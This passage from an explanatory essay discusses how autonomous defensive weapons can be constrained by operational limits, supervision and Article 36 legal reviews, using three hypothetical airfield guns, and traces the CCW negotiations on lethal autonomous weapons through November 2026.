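A commander can also prevent unclear cases instead of relying on code to handle them. If military police close the road and clear the area around it, the gun no longer needs a precise definition of "nearby". *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) groups such measures into limits on the weapon's task and settings, control of its surroundings, and supervision.

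The same limit can help the three guns in different ways:

| Limit | Reactive gun | Deliberative gun | Learning gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire only at objects less than 4 metres across | Spares transports and light aircraft that meet the speed rule | Prevents the costliest mistakes, even if the scores are wrong | Helps if the radar measures size, but less if the model estimates it |
| Fire only at targets inside the fence | Fewer harmless objects meet the conditions | Engineers have fewer possible landing points for wreckage to check | The team can train and test on the backgrounds the camera will see |
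| Switch on only during an alert | Fewer chance encounters | Fewer chance encounters | Also leaves less time for conditions to change, or for in-service learning to shift the gun's behaviour |
| Close the road and stop landings | Removes friendly aircraft that look like attackers to the rule | Removes cars that the world model or the scores may leave out | Fewer harmless objects, so fewer false alarms |

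Limits on how long a weapon operates matter more than they might seem to, because the chance of an unexpected event grows with time. If there is a 0.5% chance in any hour that an unexpected civilian aircraft crosses the zone, the chance is 11% over a day and 97% over a 30-day month. The commander can forecast events much less reliably over the longer period, even though the gun's response to the aircraft stays the same.

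Limits on target type work best when few civilian objects resemble the target. In the ICRC's example, a weapon triggered by the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit families fleeing in similar trucks. A submarine also remains a military object for as long as the weapon is active, while a truck may stop being one when the soldiers get out.

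Most of these limits affect where errors can do harm, not how the software decides. Closing the road, for example, does not correct a badly chosen penalty. Limits can also disrupt the defender's own operations. An airfield that stops landings whenever the gun is on cannot fully do its job, and an enemy can keep it closed by sending one cheap drone after another.

### When supervision helps

A supervisor needs enough time to step in and some information that the software lacks or has misread. A drone flying at 70 m/s takes about 21 seconds to get from the edge of the 2-kilometre zone to 500 metres from the runway, by which point the gun must fire. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to look at the camera image and cancel a shot can check one drone, or perhaps two. If five arrive together, the supervisor has about four seconds for each. Against a missile flying at 700 m/s, the supervisor has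 two seconds in all.

Supervision probably helps the learning gun most, because some of its mistakes are obvious to a person. Anyone looking at the image could see a cockpit on the aircraft that the gun has classified as a hostile drone. With the reactive gun, the supervisor can study the rule beforehand and watch for landing transports. The deliberative gun is harder to check, since nobody can work out in a few seconds whether it has predicted the path of the wreckage correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, but little information beyond the computer's classification.

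The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which CNAS (2023) reproduces with comments, requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching it on and off. These help an operator stop the gun, but they don't show whether the target is a drone. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, points out in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that once a defensive system has fired, its operator can prevent further shots but not recall the first. He therefore distinguishes human oversight from actual control.

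### Can settings chosen beforehand be enough?

Campaigners often call for "meaningful human control", a term introduced by Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36. Some, including Human Rights Watch, want people to control each attack, not just the operation as a whole.

Wood (2026) disputes this in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, control can come entirely from the policy loop. A commander who understands a weapon and chooses its targets, area and hours well enough can control it without watching it. He notes that requiring direct control over every attack would rule out many existing missile defences.

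Wood's main example is a weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to find tanks. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. The commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood also suggests adding sensors and requiring them to agree. This helps only if the new sensor detects a difference that the others miss. A bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, so it can match a tank on radar, sound and vibration, but a camera might show its blade.

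Settings chosen beforehand work well for a reactive system, because the commander can compare its rule with what is likely to be in the area. They can also work for a planner or a frozen model if tests have shown where it fails. Wood explicitly excludes weapons that learn in service from his argument, because their behaviour may no longer be what the commander planned for.

Wood and the ICRC draw different conclusions from the same comparison. The ICRC likens using a weapon whose effects the user can't foresee to firing blindly, and treats this as a loss of control over those effects. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, but negligently and criminally. Control in his sense establishes who is responsible for an attack, not whether the attack is acceptable, and he accepts that using an unpredictable weapon may break the law for other reasons.

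Wood and the ICRC agree on much of what a commander has to do beforehand. The ICRC also wants the user to judge, before activation, every strike the weapon might make in its area and during its active period. Live supervision lets the user act on information that arrives later. If the pilot of the light aircraft with the failing engine radios the control tower, a supervisor can switch the gun off, but settings chosen that morning can't reflect the call. Supervision matters more for a gun that stays on all night than for a missile that flies for four minutes. Wood himself says that precautions should become more extensive as the time and distance between launch and impact increase.

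He also warns that a person in the firing loop may control very little. Officers who routinely approve whatever a targeting program recommends are leaving the decision to it, even if they press the button themselves.

### What armed forces have published

Little public doctrine explains how to write rules of engagement for autonomous weapons. Armed forces usually keep the rules for particular operations secret, so they may have more guidance than outsiders can see. The general American rules date from June 2005 and were still current when the US Army's legal handbook described them in its chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020).

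Directive 3000.09 requires people who use autonomous weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement, but it doesn't specify how a programmer should code "attacking". The 2012 version also used those rules to define failure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its definition of an "unintended engagement" included civilian damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed. Testers can't fully apply this standard in advance, because commanders adapt the rules to each operation, often long after the weapon has passed its tests.

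The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) and the later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* are public guides to drafting such rules for military operations in general. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, urged the Pentagon to consider publishing principles for using weapons with autonomous functions in combat, and proposed seven.

Boddens Hosang thinks that the traditional system can cope, but that armed forces may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for specific weapons. NATO's and the European Union's standard lists already contain blanks for commanders to fill in. Rules for the airfield gun could include blanks for the distance to the nearest vehicle, the hours of operation and the accepted risk to civilians. At present, rules of engagement generally regulate what a weapon may be used for and leave its operation to the crew.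 If the airfield commander also leaves operation to the crew, a crew member or a contractor will decide whether "nearby" means 300 metres or 500.

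## Legal review and proposed international rules

A state has to decide whether using the three airfield guns would be lawful, however well they do in testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this of the more than 170 states that have joined the treaty. When one of them studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

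The duty to review a weapon begins while a state is still only studying the idea. Buchan argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) that a light review is enough at that stage, but that development usually calls for a more thorough one, and that the state must review the weapon before it enters service. A state that buys a weapon must also review it and can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or the selling state's review. A buyer of the learning gun would therefore want a contract that gives it the test results and details of the training data.

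Many states appear to neglect the duty. According to a 2019 article that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, and outsiders can't check how thorough the reviews are.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Buchan thinks every state still has a narrower duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for the law of war. This duty would require a state to review a weapon only before fielding it, and only against the law of war. An Article 36 review also covers all other international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

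### What a reviewer has to decide

The reviewer first decides which parts of the system to review. Buchan counts a sensor or program as part of the weapon if it is integral to the attack. He treats Israel's Iron Dome as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain of steps leads from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. By the same test, a review of the learning gun must cover its camera and trained model as well as its barrel and ammunition. Buchan would also review software that only recommends targets to people, because he considers it a "means" of warfare. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review such software.

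Next, the reviewer checks whether a treaty specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as one treaty does for anti-personnel mines. If none does, general rules apply. A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering or be indiscriminate. It is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.

A gun could fail either part of this test. Suppose the airfield gun fires only at attacking drones, but its shells explode on the ground when they miss, and many land on the public road. The army can direct the gun at a lawful target but can't limit its effects. Now suppose the shells destroy themselves safely in the air, but the gun fires at every fast object, including airliners. The army can't direct this gun at military targets alone, even though its effects on the ground are limited.

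The law of war does much less to protect an army's own forces from its weapons than it does to protect civilians. A legal review might therefore pass a gun that fires at friendly transports, even though testers should reject it.

Many approvals will be conditional, because a weapon that is lawful in one place can be unlawful in another. The reviewer considers normal, expected use rather than every possible misuse. The reviewer can also attach conditions, which commanders include in the rules of engagement. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist based on those results. For the airfield gun, one condition might be that military police have closed the road.

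Commanders normally judge proportionality and precautions for each attack, so legal reviewers have traditionally not assessed weapons against those rules. But an autonomous weapon does part of this work, such as identifying the target. The reviewer therefore also has to ask whether a commander who relies on the weapon could still follow those rules.

The law sets no maximum error rate. An international war crimes tribunal held people to a standard of "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, and at least two armed forces require "reasonable certainty". Some lawyers want machines to do at least as well as a trained operator, but few armed forces are likely to know their crews' error rate. If trained crews wrongly fired at one civilian aircraft in 500, testers would need about 1,500 trials without such a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the weapon was better.

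### The evidence for each type

A reviewer can ask for different evidence about each of the three guns:

| Gun | What the reviewer can ask for | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The firing conditions, the settings operators may change, and a replay of recorded air traffic | Which harmless objects will meet the conditions in new surroundings |
| Deliberative | The scores, any hard constraints, the assumptions in the world model, and the results of searches for bad decisions | What the gun will do in situations that the world model leaves out |
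| Learning, with a frozen model | The sources and labels of the training data, errors broken down by object and conditions, and the number of earlier versions that failed | Which features the model relies on, and how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs |

A lawyer can read the reactive gun's three conditions without help and see that none of them measures hostility. The lawyer can also read the deliberative gun's scores, which show how its developers weighed a wrong hit against a correct one, but needs an engineer to work out how the gun will act on those scores.

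With a trained model, the lawyer depends much more on test results. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a weapon tells civilians from combatants so well, its success may be "more luck than judgement". Shaya's radar network, for example, could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. A reviewer who knows of that result can ask for tests with the background changed or removed. Asking the developer for an explanation is less reliable, because the tools for explaining a network's output can be wrong.

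Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may restrict the system to defence or to stable surroundings, or require constant direct human control, in which case it would no longer be autonomous in the usual sense. If no condition is adequate, the state can't field the weapon.

### Which changes call for a new review?

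Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, but developers can keep changing software long after its first review. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, or when the state's legal obligations change. A cyber defence program would need another review if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not.

An edited rule is fairly easy to judge by this test. If the reactive team lowers the minimum speed from 50 m/s to 25 m/s, the gun will fire at light aircraft that were previously too slow to count as targets, so the change is material. Reviewing every adjustment would be impractical for a gun like Phalanx, whose operators set the speed limits themselves. But a reviewer can approve a range of settings in advance, such as 45 to 55 m/s, and require a new review only for settings outside it.

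Changing even one number in the value function can matter just as much. With the deliberative team's original scores, the gun fires once the probability p that an object is hostile passes 82%. If the team raises only the score for destroying a hostile drone, from 100 to 1,000, firing is worth 1,000p − 400(1 − p) and waiting is still worth 10. The gun then fires at anything more than about 29% likely to be hostile. A lawyer who hears only that the army has put a higher value on stopping drones could easily miss that the gun will fire at objects that are probably harmless. Approving the switching point is therefore safer than approving each score separately.

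Retraining is harder to assess, because two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose the old and new models each misclassify 200 of the same 10,000 test images, with no errors in common. If most of the new model's errors are on images of air ambulances, which the old model classified correctly, the army has a materially different weapon, although the accuracy is still 98%. The reviewer needs to see the images that the two models classify differently.

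Comparing the parameters would be much less useful. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) writes that people often overstate the worry that changing a model's parameters invalidates its legal review. Changing individual parameters does not fundamentally alter how the model behaves.

States word their triggers differently, as examples in Kwik's paper show. The last two columns apply each trigger to a retrained model and to a fault that someone discovers in an unchanged weapon:

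| Whose approach | What triggers a new review | Retrained model | Newly discovered fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Any change in a system's use or capability | Yes, if its capability changes | Not by itself |
| Belgium | Relevant new information | Probably, since it comes with new test results | Yes |
| United States | Substantial differences in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures | Yes, if the difference is substantial | Not by itself |
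| Buchan | A material change, or a change in the law | Yes, if the change is material | No |

The American wording comes from Directive 3000.09 and concerns approval by senior officials, not the legal review. It is useful here because it covers changes outside the weapon. Moving the reactive gun to an airfield with regular civilian flights would not change its code but could make its use unlawful. An enemy could also invalidate the assumptions behind an approval by painting drones to look like air ambulances.

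### Weapons that learn between reviews

A weapon that learns in service can change materially without anyone modifying it. To complete the review before delivery, the reviewer would have to foresee what the weapon might encounter, how its behaviour would change in response, and whether each resulting behaviour would be lawful. That is probably feasible only if the developers tightly constrain what the weapon can learn.

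Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews in the field. Australia's official guide, which Buchan cites, extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their use in service. But Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield, so a field review that finds the gun has already learned to fire at light aircraft comes too late.

Under a legal argument published in 2023, field reviews are acceptable within limits. Each review has to cover how the weapon behaves now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. If the reviewer can't be sufficiently sure the weapon will stay within those bounds, the state has not met its obligation. The acceptable degree of freedom to learn therefore depends on the legal risk the learning creates.

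The gun with the moving speed limit shows how strict this condition can be. Its limit starts at 50 m/s and moves a tenth of the way towards the speed of each approaching object. Suppose the reviewer has approved limits from 45 to 55 m/s. One decoy flying at 100 m/s moves the limit to 55, and a second moves it to 59.5, outside the approved range. If such decoys are possible, the army would need a new review after every object. If the limit moved only a hundredth of the way each time, it would stay in the approved range for ten decoys, but an attacker could send that many in a morning, so a monthly review would not be safe in either case.

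With fixed bounds of 45 and 55 m/s on the gun's limit, a single review could cover every value the limit might take. A neural network has no such simple bounds, so its developers might have to freeze the part that identifies targets.

Under the 2023 argument, a weapon needs a new review when learning changes its behaviour in ways that matter legally, but not when learning only improves how it pursues a fixed goal. For example, a gun could learn to aim further ahead of a moving drone without a new review, provided that the risk of unlawful harm does not rise, but it would need one if it learned to take shots closer to civilians than its earlier review assumed. These cases can be hard to separate in practice, because aiming further ahead also changes where missed rounds fall, and at the airfield they might fall on the road.

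Reviewers would also need access to the weapons. Twenty guns that learn separately could need twenty reviews, some during combat. Researchers are working on systems that would report their own changes, so that users know when a review may be due. Software can report that a speed limit has changed by 3 m/s much more easily than it can determine whether the change affects anyone the law protects.

### When the weapon stays the same but knowledge changes

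Buchan rejects the idea that Article 36 requires continuous review throughout a weapon's life. Kwik largely agrees, and finds it hard to read the article's wording as imposing a duty to keep reviewing a weapon after adoption. But he recommends that armed forces do so as good practice, and calls this "iterative review".

His main reason is a kind of failure that most review triggers miss. In an invented example, an army uses autonomous drones in one region for a month. The software misclassifies civilians because of a traditional clothing pattern seen from a particular angle, and the drones kill several of them. The testers had checked the region's usual clothing, but not from that angle. The army now knows about the fault, but nobody has modified the drones and the region has not changed. Freezing the model would not have helped, because the fault was there from the start.

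Written rules can have the same problem. Suppose the airfield's records show that air ambulances often approach the runway at more than 50 m/s. The reactive gun has always been ready to fire at them, but the reviewer did not know they flew there.

Under iterative review, every approval is provisional. The armed force collects evidence from operations without waiting for complaints, and revises the approval as soon as the evidence requires it. In the clothing example, the reviewer could forbid the drones' use in regions where people wear such patterns. Kwik does not expect a new review to find the drones unlawful everywhere.

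Buchan's approach takes fewer resources and gives commanders a more settled answer. Its weakness is that Article 36 alone would not require anyone to reconsider a weapon when a new fault is discovered. The law would still require commanders to take precautions in each attack, but they can do this properly only if they know about the fault.

Kwik's approach addresses the fault directly, but it needs staff, data and honest reporting, which poorer states may not afford. He admits that a formal review would probably take longer than the month in his example, so he wants units to share reports during an operation. If ten platoons each record one mistaken strike, each commander may assume it happened by chance, but a headquarters that receives all ten reports can look for a common cause.

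Kwik cites research that found the data in American after-strike assessments were often incomplete. Most assessments concentrate on whether the strike achieved its military aim and rarely account for its effects on civilians. An iterative review that relied on such records could miss the same civilian deaths as the original tests.

### Should international rules turn on type or on predictability?

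Article 36 leaves each state to judge whether its own weapons are lawful. Many governments also want common rules, which could prohibit a type of software or set a standard of predictability for every type.

A rule based on system type has a practical advantage because inspectors with access to a weapon could check whether its parameters change in service. But a ban on all learning systems would forbid a frozen model that helps a gun avoid firing at airliners, while allowing a landmine. Developers could also get around the ban by using data to find the best speed limit, such as 50 m/s, and typing it into a hand-written rule. The gun would then behave exactly like one that learned the same limit in training and then stopped learning.

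Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and which precautions are feasible. The ICRC argues that unpredictable autonomous weapons should be prohibited because a commander who can't foresee what the weapon will hit can't make these judgments. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) presents such a prohibition as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC has also said that states should avoid autonomous weapons that use machine learning to process data, because it makes them less predictable.

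*Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes a SIPRI exercise on these questions, in which 22 experts met in Stockholm in January 2024 to discuss hypothetical weapons. They included military lawyers and government advisers from six continents, as well as people from universities, campaign groups and the ICRC.

One of the weapons was a loitering munition that attacked tanks, used hand-written rules to recognize them, and was 85% accurate in clear weather and open surroundings. Many participants thought 85% was too low in any circumstances. Others wanted to know what happened in the other 15% of cases, and would have accepted the weapon if it then hit the ground without doing excessive harm. Participants agreed that accuracy of 50% or less would probably make a weapon indiscriminate wherever it was used.

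The organizers then changed the design so that machine learning during development raised the munition's accuracy from 85% to 95% but made its behaviour harder to predict. About half of the participants considered any use of machine learning for target recognition unacceptable, even with the higher accuracy. The other half thought that strict limits on time and area could make up for the unpredictability. Participants agreed far more about learning in service. Most said that a weapon that kept learning to recognize targets after activation should be off limits in every context.

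The split over machine learning raises the main objection to judging weapons by their predictability, which is that predictability can be a poor guide to harm. Per hundred decisions, the learned version makes 5 errors and the hand-written one makes 15. A ban that favoured the hand-written version could therefore lead to more deaths, though that depends on what each version hits by mistake. The learned version would do more harm if all 5 of its errors hit buses and 14 of the hand-written version's 15 left the munition in an empty field.

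Suppose one weapon harms one civilian in each of 100 attacks, while another harms nobody in 99 attacks and ten civilians in the remaining one. The first is easier to predict but does ten times as much harm. However, the law already restricts harm that a commander can foresee, so a rule against unpredictable weapons would add to the existing rules instead of replacing them. If the army knows that the second weapon fails once in 100 attacks, the commander can count an average of 0.1 civilian casualties per attack when judging proportionality, so a rule against effects that nobody can anticipate need not forbid that weapon. The case for a ban is much stronger when nobody knows whether the failure rate is one in 100 or one in five.

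According to Bruun, the United States has argued that banning autonomous weapons wherever civilians are present could be counterproductive, because a more accurate autonomous weapon with a smaller warhead might endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives in an attack on a populated area. This argument depends on good evidence of accuracy in populated areas, which is difficult to collect.

The experts were evenly split over a munition for attacking soldiers in trenches. Those against it doubted that any system could reliably recognize soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Some also objected that reducing a person to data points was dehumanizing, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon.

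The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, separate from its proposals on predictability. Its working paper also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because even a weapon that recognizes its target perfectly could strike a civilian vehicle that soldiers had borrowed but were no longer using.

Bruun suggests building the rules around human agency, meaning users' ability to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. This covers more than predictability, since a user might foresee a harmful attack but be unable to stop it. This approach would also allow a simple rule about learning in service alongside a general standard for all types.

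### What the Geneva drafts require

The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been moving towards a standard of this kind. Its draft of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon system if the weapon's effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This test of broad predictability applies whatever software the weapon uses, so either a landmine or a drone with a trained classifier could fail it.

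The draft refers to learning only once, where it says states should ensure that a system can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It doesn't define mission parameters, but they might be the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, which it lists as ways to limit an operation. If so, a classifier could keep learning in service without changing any of them. The gun would still be set to fire at hostile drones, but the classifier might now apply that label to different objects. Approval by an operator who hadn't studied the updates might also count as human intervention.

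The draft is closer to Buchan than to Kwik on when a weapon needs a new review. Under the draft, states should review modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. An edited firing rule, a new value function and a retrained model could all qualify, but a newly discovered fault in an unchanged weapon would not. The provisions on learning and modifications use "should", which is weaker than the outright prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit.

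A July 2026 draft of the group's final report addressed narrow predictability more directly. According to the ICRC, it kept the prohibition, required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and included requirements for traceability and explainability. These requirements would be harder to meet with a trained network than with a gun that has three written conditions. The word "adequately" leaves room for disagreement about how predictable and reliable a weapon must be.

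States kept negotiating the report before adopting it in September, so the adopted text may differ from the July wording. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, judges that the adopted report understates the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down.

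States also disagree about what such wording would change. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law. On that reading, a state could accept the text without changing how it uses or reviews its weapons.

### The November 2026 decision

Support for a treaty had grown before the convention's review conference met in November. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 supported it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028,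 CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Løvold describes how the wording changed on the last night. At around two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference then told the experts to elaborate an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

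The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The deleted words matter especially for unpredictable weapons, because the December draft framed its main test of predictability as a prohibition. The experts can still include that prohibition in the new instrument, but only if no state objects.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Willing states could agree on a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
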